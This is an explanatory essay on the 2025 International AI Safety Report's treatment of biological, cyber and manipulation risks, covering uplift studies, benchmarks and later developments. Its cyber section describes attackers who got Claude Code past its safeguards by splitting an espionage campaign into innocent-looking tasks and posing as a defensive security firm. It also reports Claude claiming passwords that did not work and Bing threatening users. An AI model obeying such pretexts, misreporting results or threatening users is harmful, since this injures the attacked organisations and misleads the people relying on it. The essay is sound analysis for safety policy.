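# The International AI Safety Report 2025 on Malicious Use: Biological, Cyber and Manipulation Risks

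## How the report was made and how it weighs evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it can cause and how developers can limit that harm. General-purpose AI is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The definition covers ChatGPT as well as models that handle many tasks within one science, such as AlphaFold 3, a model of biological molecules. The UK government published the report on 29 January 2025, shortly before an international AI summit in Paris. The report's chapter on risks opens with malicious use, meaning the deliberate use of AI to harm individuals, organisations or society.

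### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Governments agreed to the project in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. As host, the United Kingdom commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead it. The UK AI Safety Institute housed the secretariat, according to the UK government (2025). Bengio explained in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the project was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments.

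Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues prepared an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), for the Seoul summit in May 2024. It brought together 75 experts, including a panel of nominees from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. By January 2025 the number of experts had grown to 96, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had added a nominee to the panel. The wording on some risks also became stronger. In the interim version, the experts wrote that AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks "could emerge", and that researchers debated how likely they were. In January 2025 they wrote that evidence of these risks was "gradually emerging".

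The Associated Press, in *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks*, reported that 30 countries, including the United States and China, backed the report. Governments nominated the panel members, but the experts had full discretion over the content. A disclaimer in the *International AI Safety Report* states that the text does not represent the views of any supporting government, or of Bengio or any other individual contributor. Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the report. The experts synthesised existing research and recommended no policy, leaving governments to decide how cautious to be about uncertain risks.

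The acknowledgements list the companies that commented on the text as reviewers: Advai, Anthropic, Cohere, Deloitte, G42, Google DeepMind, Harmony Intelligence, Hugging Face, IBM, Lelapa AI, Meta, Microsoft, Shutterstock and Zhipu.ai. OpenAI is not among them, although its models are the source of some of the report's most important evidence.

Much of what is known about the most capable models comes from the companies that sell them, and the experts marked such sources with an asterisk in the reference list. The asterisk means that a for-profit AI company published the work, or that it is a preprint and at least half its authors work for such companies. OpenAI's safety document for its o1 model has one. The asterisk does not reduce the weight given to a source. The experts judged quality separately, looking for original work that describes its methods, admits its limitations, deals fairly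 with objections and has influenced other scientists. They did not insist on peer review, because the field moves too fast for it.

### How the experts sorted the risks

The *International AI Safety Report* divides risks into three classes. Malicious use requires someone who intends harm. Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intends, as when a chatbot gives false medical advice. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society, and include job losses and whole industries depending on a few suppliers.

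Under malicious use the experts described four kinds of activity:

- harm to individuals through fake content, which covers scams, blackmail, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM)
- manipulation of public opinion
- cyber offence, or hacking
- biological and chemical attacks

Fake content includes deepfakes, which are AI-generated audio or video showing real people saying or doing what they did not say or do.

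The report describes several harms as "already well established", including three malicious uses of AI, which are scams, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. It places hacking and biological attack among the risks for which evidence was still emerging. Some of the 96 experts thought such risks were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within a few years.

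"Established" here means that the harm certainly happens, even if nobody has counted the cases. The experts wrote that reliable statistics on AI-generated fake content were lacking, partly because banks hesitate to admit fraud and victims of sexual deepfakes often stay silent. Manipulation of public opinion doesn't fit clearly into either group, and the summary of key findings leaves it out of both. The experts had good evidence that AI can write persuasive text, but very little on whether campaigns that use such text have any effect.

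### Uplift, marginal risk and open weights

Three terms recur in the evidence on every one of these risks.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools, such as the internet. Suppose two groups of beginners try to repair a bicycle, one with online videos and the other with the same videos and a chatbot. If 50% of the first group and 60% of the second succeed, the chatbot's uplift is ten percentage points.

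Marginal risk is the risk a new tool adds to what existing technology already makes possible. A fourth shop selling kitchen knives adds almost nothing to a town's risk of stabbings, even though knives are dangerous. Marginal risk concerns the danger that results from uplift in a person's abilities, and the two ideas are close enough that the *International AI Safety Report* calls studies that assess marginal risk "uplift studies".

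Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Once a developer has released the weights, it cannot recall them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2024, fits on a USB stick. Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards far more easily than those of a model that stays on its developer's servers.

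A marginal-risk judgment depends on the baseline. If a company compares each new model with the tools already on the market, including last year's models, each increase in risk can look small while the total grows. The experts called this the "boiling frog" scenario. They proposed setting a tolerable level of risk first and measuring each release against it.

### A text that was dated on publication

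The experts considered research published before 5 December 2024. After that date, but before the report was published, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note about them at the front of the report. The model had done markedly better than any earlier model on some of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On one abstract reasoning test, it reached a level that Bengio said he had thought out of reach until recently.

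OpenAI achieved these scores by letting o3 use more computing power on each problem, a method known as inference scaling. This is expensive, but the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model in January 2025 that developers could reduce the cost. Bengio concluded that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and asked readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written. He noted that AI's earlier advances in science and programming had produced new evidence of cyber and biological risk. He also wrote that nobody yet had evidence of o3's effects in the real world, so the results neither confirmed nor ruled out a major new danger.

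### The evidence dilemma

Bengio's note describes one instance of a general problem, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". The argument has four premises:

1. The capabilities of AI, and the risks that come with them, can rise suddenly.
2. Policymakers will therefore often have to decide before much scientific evidence exists.
3. Early measures that rest on weak evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary.
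4. Waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, or make mitigation impossible.

If all four hold, policymakers risk a serious mistake whichever way they go.

The experts had two good examples of sudden rises. Cheating with AI in schools and universities went from negligible to widespread within a year. On SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix faults in real software, the best score climbed from 2% in October 2023 to 42% about a year later. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a calmer view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats AI as continuous with earlier technologies, whose effects on society arrive gradually. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI normal. The two sides are partly talking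 about different things, since test scores can jump while the effects on society take years. But slow adoption is less reassuring for malicious use than for the economy at large, because a swindler can take up a new tool in an afternoon, without the years a hospital needs to rebuild its procedures around it.

Both sides of the policy debate agree that evidence about AI risks is scarce, but they disagree about what to conclude from that. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that lawmakers should keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risks of AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his argument and responds that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened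 users in 2023. Some effects are hard to study in a laboratory, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine flights before it exploded. These are good reasons not to be much reassured by missing evidence, but they cannot show that a particular risk is large.

Casper and colleagues also question how much is lost by acting early, and this is their strongest objection to the dilemma. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, for example, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Weak evidence can justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label produces information. They list fifteen process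 measures, including government registration of powerful models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

They consider two objections. The first is that such rules burden developers. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding of these things. That is convincing for the largest companies but less so for small ones, although the thresholds of cost or computing power that the paper defends would exempt many of those. The second objection is that paperwork leads to heavier regulation later. They answer that if it does, the information will have persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

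Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, and they warn that drastic interventions, premised on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI, would make matters much worse. On this view, a government can hold off on restricting AI and still prepare for its misuse. The reply is that resilience also takes years to build, so governments would have to start on incomplete evidence too. Some decisions also cannot wait for better evidence, because a developer who has released the weights of a dangerous model cannot get them back.

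So the dilemma applies to bans and restrictions, but much less to rules that make companies disclose what they know. It hardly arises for scams and intimate imagery, where the harm is already happening. A review in the legal journal Jotwell similarly notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's case for restraint does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

The experts saw early warning systems as a partial solution. Some companies have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards. Other schemes require a developer to provide evidence of safety before release. Both depend on tests that can detect the danger in time, and the experts judged existing tests too immature for that. Users found ways around the safeguards of OpenAI's o1 within days of its release.

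Several of these critics helped to write the report. Casper and Kapoor were in its writing group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Krueger and Hadfield-Menell are not listed as contributors, though Hadfield-Menell is thanked in the Interim Report. Rishi Bommasani also worked on the 2025 report, as did six of his sixteen co-authors on *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article that called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues found the article's proposals too vague, and objected that five of its authors had company ties the article did not disclose. The asterisks in the report's reference list are based on the affiliations that authors give, so they would not mark ties of that kind.

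### Reception and later editions

Press coverage focused on the range of dangers and the uncertainty about them. Milmo's Guardian article, *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* (2025), went through the findings risk by risk and noted that opinion on human extinction varied. Computer Weekly's *First international AI safety report published* stressed the experts' uncertainty about the nature of many threats and how best to respond to them.

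Bengio presented the report in Paris on 6 February 2025 and warned of harmful effects from the race between AI companies, as Free Malaysia Today reported in *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). The summit took little action on the report. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing declaration, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity.

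A second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. More than 100 experts worked on it, again under Bengio, with a panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The United States withheld its support this time. The United Nations has also set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which gives governments a second standing source of advice on the same questions.

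## Biological and chemical weapons: how much does AI help?

General-purpose AI lowers some of the barriers to making biological and chemical weapons for both novices and experts, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Its contributors were unsure how much this help would be of practical use to a novice, and stressed that making such a weapon would still require expertise, materials and skilled laboratory work.

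The International AI Safety Report 2025 usually uses "novice" to mean someone with at most a bachelor's degree in a relevant subject, and "expert" to mean someone with a PhD or more. AI might help a novice make a weapon that already exists, while an expert might use it to save effort or design something worse. The report considers nuclear and radiological weapons a smaller worry because the materials are so hard to get. Most of the evidence concerns biology. Developers tend to test for pandemics and similar catastrophes, and the report notes that chemical weapons and toxins get overlooked as a result.

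### Why a good plan is not enough

Developing a weapon involves roughly the same stages as developing a medicine. Someone has to plan the project, obtain materials, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the substance in a stable form, and release it. Chatbots mostly help with planning and advice. Even some state programmes have failed at mass production and delivery.

Some invented numbers show why the later stages matter so much. Suppose that success at each of the five stages is independent of the others, and that a person without AI has a 0.5 chance of producing a workable plan and a 0.2 chance at each of the other four stages. The chance of getting through all five is

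0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0008,

or 8 in 10,000. If AI raises the chance of a workable plan to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the overall chance becomes 0.9 × 0.2⁴ = 0.00144, or about 14 in 10,000. Even a perfect plan could only double the original figure.

Now suppose that AI also raises the chance of success at each of the other four stages from 0.2 to 0.3. These small improvements multiply, so the overall chance rises to 0.9 × 0.3⁴ = 0.00729, about nine times the original. Real stages are not independent, since a person who does well at one will probably do well at the next. A patient person can also try again after a failure. Both would make success more likely than this calculation implies.

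### From GPT-4 to o1

When the Interim Report came out in May 2024, two experiments had compared chatbots with the internet, and neither had found a significant gain.

One came from RAND, a US research institute. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked twelve teams of three people to play attackers and write a plan for a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult, one team had only the internet and two teams had the internet and a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. Eight specialists in biology or security then scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, so that good logistics could not make up for unworkable biology.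 A plan with scores of 9 and 1 gets a 3 this way, instead of the 5 it would get from an ordinary average.

The teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and the teams without them 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. No team wrote a plan that the judges considered satisfactory. But only four teams worked without a chatbot, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. One of the two chatbots also refused many of the questions. Who was on the team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. An extra team of people experienced with chatbots got the highest score, 5.24, mainly by reading academic papers carefully. But a smaller panel scored that team, without the discussion that lowered the other teams' marks.

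The RAND researchers also examined 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering about fifty years. Thirty-six of them involved a biological weapon, and the median death toll in those attacks was zero.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the other, larger experiment. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 people with at least one university biology course answered questions about five stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave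 "at most a mild uplift".

Critics disputed OpenAI's statistical analysis, Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. OpenAI had applied a correction that sets a stricter standard for significance, and its results would have been significant without it. Walsh also thought that both teams had overstated their conclusions, since RAND had tested only planning and OpenAI only the ability to find information. OpenAI's scoring was also harsh, because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones.

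Test results for OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, are the main reason the report's wording on biological risk became stronger in January 2025. Evaluators preferred o1's plans to plans by experts with PhDs 72% of the time, and found details in them that they could not find online. They preferred its laboratory instructions to those of PhDs 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4. The model spotted errors in laboratory plans with 73% accuracy, up from 57%. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and raised its rating of the risk from "low" to "medium".

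These percentages compare o1's documents with people's documents, so they don't measure uplift, which would require comparing people who have o1 with people who don't. The evaluators may also have preferred o1's documents partly because they were thorough. In the GPT-4 study, people with the model wrote longer answers, and OpenAI could not tell whether they knew more or had just written more down. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that o1's instructions often left out vital safety information, so a beginner who followed them could get hurt.

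OpenAI did not test whether o1 was useful to novices, though it had done so for its previous model, GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an experiment in which novices and experts answered questions with the help of either the internet or GPT-4o. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) quotes OpenAI's reason for thinking that early versions of o1 would not enable non-experts to make a biological threat, which is that making one takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". This was plausible, but only an experiment with novices in a laboratory could show whether it was true.

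### Biological design tools

AI models trained on biological data raise a different concern because they can design proteins that do not exist in nature. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo can design proteins that attach to their targets up to 300 times more strongly than existing alternatives. This is useful for medicine, but similar precision could make a toxin more potent. Most of these tools still require technical knowledge, and a design is harmless until someone turns it into physical material. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA therefore screen orders for resemblance to known hazards. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues found that some screening programs could not reliably recognise hazardous proteins that AI had redesigned. After the developers updated the software, the average detection rate rose to 97%. This figure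 covers only the designs that computer predictions rated more likely to work like the original protein, and nobody made the proteins to test those predictions. The journal *Science* later published the work as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University took the risk seriously but said that many of the designs may be too difficult to produce in useful quantities.

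### What nobody could measure

Much of the uncertainty in January 2025 came from secrecy. Governments classify what they know about would-be attackers and the technical problems that hold them back, and companies keep some of their test results confidential. The law also prevents researchers from building a biological weapon to test whether a chatbot helps. They often study harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and then have to guess how far the results apply to weapons. Even publishing a study can be legally risky, as Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) explain in the second edition of the report.

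Researchers also use "novice" to mean different things. Some mean any member of the public, others mean people with a degree in biology, and some don't define it. OpenAI's students were more educated and experienced than the company had expected, with a median age of 25. Mouton and colleagues included two extra teams who knew little about biology or chatbots but had relevant operational experience. Both teams had a chatbot, but their plans ranked last and third from last out of fifteen. If "novice" can mean either kind of person, claims that AI does or does not help novices are hard to interpret.

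Nobody had published a trial of novices doing laboratory work with AI, so the contributors considered it debatable whether the risk as a whole was credible.

### The trial with 153 novices

A year later, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported such a trial. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' practical experience of the relevant techniques. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff assessing the results did not know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an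 AI industry body, partly funded the trial but did not control its design.

The participants had five tasks, which together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

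Only nine people did, four with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). So there was no sign of uplift on the main measure.

The secondary results were better for AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference was significant. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps across four of the tasks, and the AI group was ahead on 21.

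The researchers then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and even a lower chance of success with AI, but it makes a very large effect unlikely. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. The trial showed no sign of gains multiplying from stage to stage, as they do in the invented example, though with nine finishers it could hardly have detected this.

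The participants' chat logs help explain the modest gains. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. One of the available models, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of experts on a virology troubleshooting test, according to Clare and colleagues, so a model can evidently do very well on such a test without being much help to a beginner in the lab.

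The trial has serious limits, the biggest being that so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Limited skill with chatbots may also have held participants back, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, although people who used AI more did not do better. AI companies have also released much stronger models since the trial. Still, the results fit the January 2025 judgment fairly well, because AI made some early steps easier but not the difficult laboratory work.

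### Sceptics and their critics

Peppin and colleagues had made the sceptical case in December 2024, concluding that biological harm from AI was a future risk and not yet an immediate threat. They argued that information is only an early part of a long chain of steps, and that no study had linked better information to success at the later stages. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain and to concentrate on models built for biology instead of all general-purpose AI. The thirteen authors include Casper, Kapoor and Bommasani, and four people who worked for the AI developers Cohere or Mistral AI.

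Their case relies partly on studies that found no significant uplift, but these are weak evidence because they were too small to rule out a moderate effect. The argument about the chain is much stronger. It holds as long as AI helps mainly with information, but weakens as AI gets better at guiding people through practical work.

The US National Academies took a similar view of design tools in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), finding that existing ones could design toxins and other fairly simple molecules, but not a new virus from scratch. Clare and colleagues report that researchers have since used an AI model to generate a substantially modified virus that infects bacteria, not people.

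Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that sceptics overestimate tacit knowledge as a barrier. Tacit knowledge is practical skill supposedly learned only by doing. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. One case doesn't show how many others would fail, and growing a virus is a different kind of work. But the novice trial gives their argument some support. More than half of the participants with only internet access grew cells, which the researchers had expected beginners to find much harder.

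### What the companies did

In 2025, while this argument was still unsettled, OpenAI (ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4) and Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) all released models with extra safeguards, such as filters on users' questions and the models' answers. Clare and colleagues explain that the companies' tests could not rule out that such models would help novices make weapons, though OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they had no definitive evidence of this. The evidence dilemma makes this kind of precaution difficult, and taking it reversed the burden of proof. In 2024 OpenAI had raised its rating because a test showed a new ability, but a year later the failure to show that a model was safe was enough reason to act.

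Anthropic now uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached only the lower threshold.

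It has become harder to judge whether a model has crossed the higher threshold. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September 2026, after several automated and human-run tests, the company concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold either. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of that decision, noted that the latest automated test it knew of for this threshold dated from May.

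The safeguards inconvenience ordinary users. Anthropic releases the same underlying model in two forms. The public one, Fable, has additional restrictions on biology, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that with Fable 5, a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biological questions went to a weaker model instead. Most biological design tools, by contrast, are open-weight, so their developers cannot enforce such restrictions. Clare and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools, which found that only 3% had any safeguards.

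## Cyberattacks: does AI favour attackers or defenders?

In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* judged that AI-assisted hacking posed "growing but currently limited" risks. General-purpose AI could manage hacking tasks of low and medium complexity, and hackers working for governments were exploring how to use it to survey their targets. Eight months earlier, the Interim Report had found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated attacks.

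Hacking skills are useful to both attackers and defenders. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can use it to break in or get it repaired, so better AI may leave computers more or less secure, depending on who uses it first and how quickly everyone else responds. The International AI Safety Report 2025 calls this the attacker–defender balance and describes AI's effect on it as unclear.

### Finding a flaw and breaking into a network

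An attack on an organisation usually starts with reconnaissance, learning what software the target runs and who works there. The attacker then gets into one computer, perhaps through a deceptive email or a flaw in a program exposed to the internet. Next, the attacker gains wider permissions, moves to other machines, and finally copies data or installs ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Each step depends on the results of the last, and the attacker has to avoid detection throughout.

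Looking for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, is a much narrower job than attacking a network. Anyone can read the code of an open source program. An AI model can analyse it, identify possible mistakes and run the program to check them, with nobody watching for intruders. An attacker inside an unfamiliar network sees only how machines respond to probing. A single wrong character can make an approach fail, often with no hint why.

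The International AI Safety Report 2025 described AI's success at hacking networks as low to moderate and said that no published system had yet carried out a real intrusion on its own. State-sponsored groups had reportedly used AI for simpler tasks, such as translating technical papers, fixing scripts and analysing publicly known flaws.

### What the tests measured

The 2025 report states that OpenAI's o1 detected 79% of the flaws in one test, compared with 21% for GPT-4o. The result comes from *AI Cyber Risk Benchmark* (Ristea, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2024). Mavroudis also belonged to the report's writing group. The test used a modified copy of Nginx, a widely used web server, with flaws planted in it for a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. An early version of o1, o1-preview, triggered 11 of the 14 flaws and GPT-4o triggered three. The paper gives o1-preview's success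 rate as 65%, apparently because the researchers divided by 17, counting three numbered flaws that were missing from the software.

"Detected" overstates what the models did, because Ristea and colleagues gave each model the files that contained the flaw, told it which kind of error to cause, and repaired the other flaws so that they would not distract it. The model then had up to eight attempts to write an input that caused the error. A real attacker would first have to find the right files. Only one of the six models, o1-preview, showed the improvement. OpenAI's smaller o1-mini triggered only two flaws. The newest version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet also triggered two, one fewer than the previous version. But each of o1-preview's successes cost only about $2.80.

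*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a broader test of 40 tasks from recent hacking competitions. In each task, the player has to find a secret piece of text by exploiting one or more flaws. In one task, the files contain the username and password for a website, and a programming mistake lets the player get past its second login check. The AI system can type commands into a computer, see the results and try again. The best score rose from four tasks (10%) for Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, to seven (17.5%) for the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

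The third result involved a dangerous flaw that nobody had planted. Google Project Zero (2024), a Google team that looks for security flaws, reported that an AI agent called Big Sleep had found it in SQLite, a widely used database program. The team gave the agent recent changes to the code and asked it to look for related problems that the programmers might have missed. The agent found that the program could write data outside the memory set aside for it. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they heard about it, before it had reached an official release.

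The team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, a standard method that tests a program with many automatically generated inputs, but did not find it in 150 hours of processor time. The team still thought a fuzzer built specifically for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. The result therefore showed that AI could add to existing tools, but not that it outperformed them.

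### Eleven minutes and thirty-five minutes

Two figures in the 2025 report seem to conflict. Several models, including pairs in which one model advised another, performed about as well as people who had around 35 minutes for each task. But models without guidance could not solve any Cybench task that took the best human teams more than 11 minutes.

The difference lies mostly in whose time the researchers measured. The fastest team in a competition needed 11 minutes, but most people would take longer over the same task, and many might need more than 35. The 35-minute figure also describes performance across a set of tasks, where successes on easy ones make up for failures on hard ones, while the 11-minute figure marks the hardest task that any model solved unaided. Cybench's hardest task took the fastest team 24 hours and 54 minutes, so the models were still far from solving the whole benchmark.

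Neither figure directly measures the danger of real attacks. Tests can exaggerate what AI can do because the models may have seen the code or published solutions during training. Competition tasks also tend to isolate a single skill, and no defender is trying to detect the attacker.

But tests can also make AI look less capable than it is. Researchers may not know how to get the best out of a model, and most tests give no credit for a near miss. On one of the Nginx flaws, o1-preview refused to help during some attempts, which probably contributed to its failure. On another, GPT-4o wrote an input that would have worked if one word, the type of request, had been different. A moderately experienced hacker might have spotted the mistake. The 2025 report accordingly lists attacks by people and AI working together among the main gaps in the evidence.

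### When attackers would gain

The experts thought AI was likely to shift the balance towards attackers only under specific conditions, such as when it automates the tasks needed for an attack but not the matching defence. Someone who hides a flaw in a computer chip, for example, chooses how well to conceal it, while the defender has to look everywhere. AI can also help defenders here, by finding mistakes in a chip's design before the chip is made.

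The other condition was that attackers get the best AI and some defenders do not. A hospital may have a small security budget and a mix of old systems. Criminals can try new software freely, while the operator of an electricity substation has to be cautious because a faulty update could cut off the power.

Even if AI checked every new program before release, decades of old code would remain in use. The experts warned of a transition period in which attackers can search this code with AI faster than defenders can repair it. Repairs are slow because organisations have to test a patch before installing it on systems they depend on. Many systems remained vulnerable to Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, for weeks after a patch was available.

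Some invented numbers show how faster attacks create danger even when defenders work no more slowly than before. Suppose that a flaw becomes public, that a company takes 20 days to install the patch, and that attackers need 30 days to build a working attack. The company finishes with 10 days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the company is exposed for 20 − 2 = 18 days. The effect varies with the speed of the organisation:

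| Time to install the patch | Exposure when an attack takes 30 days to build | Exposure when it takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | none | none |
| 20 days | none | 18 days |
| 60 days | 30 days | 58 days |

If AI also helped the company patch twice as fast, in 10 days, the company would still be exposed for 8 days. This calculation assumes that both sides learn of the flaw at the same time. An attacker who finds it first has a head start that faster patching cannot remove.

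*International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (October 2025) drew on an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's main adviser on computer security. The time available to deal with a newly published flaw had already fallen to days in some cases. The NCSC was almost certain (at least 95% confident) that AI would make attacks more effective and efficient by 2027, but it also saw an opportunity for defensive tools.

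### From helper to hacker

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, described a group that the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of important decisions. The attackers had divided the operation into innocent-looking pieces and told Claude it was helping a security company with defensive tests.

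Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, questioned how the attackers could get such reliable work out of a model that gave everyone else refusals and mistakes. Others complained that Anthropic had not released the technical traces they needed to check its claims. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and that the attackers relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools. The sceptics had a good case that AI had not made these attackers unusually skilled, but attackers with ordinary skills can still go after more targets if AI does most of the labour.

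By February 2026, AI had found 77% of the flaws in real software in one competition, and criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Clare et al., 2026). The report's experts remained uncertain whether AI would help attackers or defenders more.

AI models then became able to break into networks, which had been the harder problem for them. The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, builds simulated company networks for AI models to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company's network. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) compiles the public evidence about the model's hacking abilities.

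The institute's next networks were harder, but AI models broke into the hardest of them in December. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

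The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so a member of the public could not expect the same help. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. Avoiding detection is a large part of a real attack, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack successfully. Even so, the test covers much of what AI could not do in January 2025, and "low- and medium-complexity" no longer describes what the best models can do.

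Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that AI models also got into real outside systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. The observation that no published system had carried out a real intrusion alone is therefore out of date.

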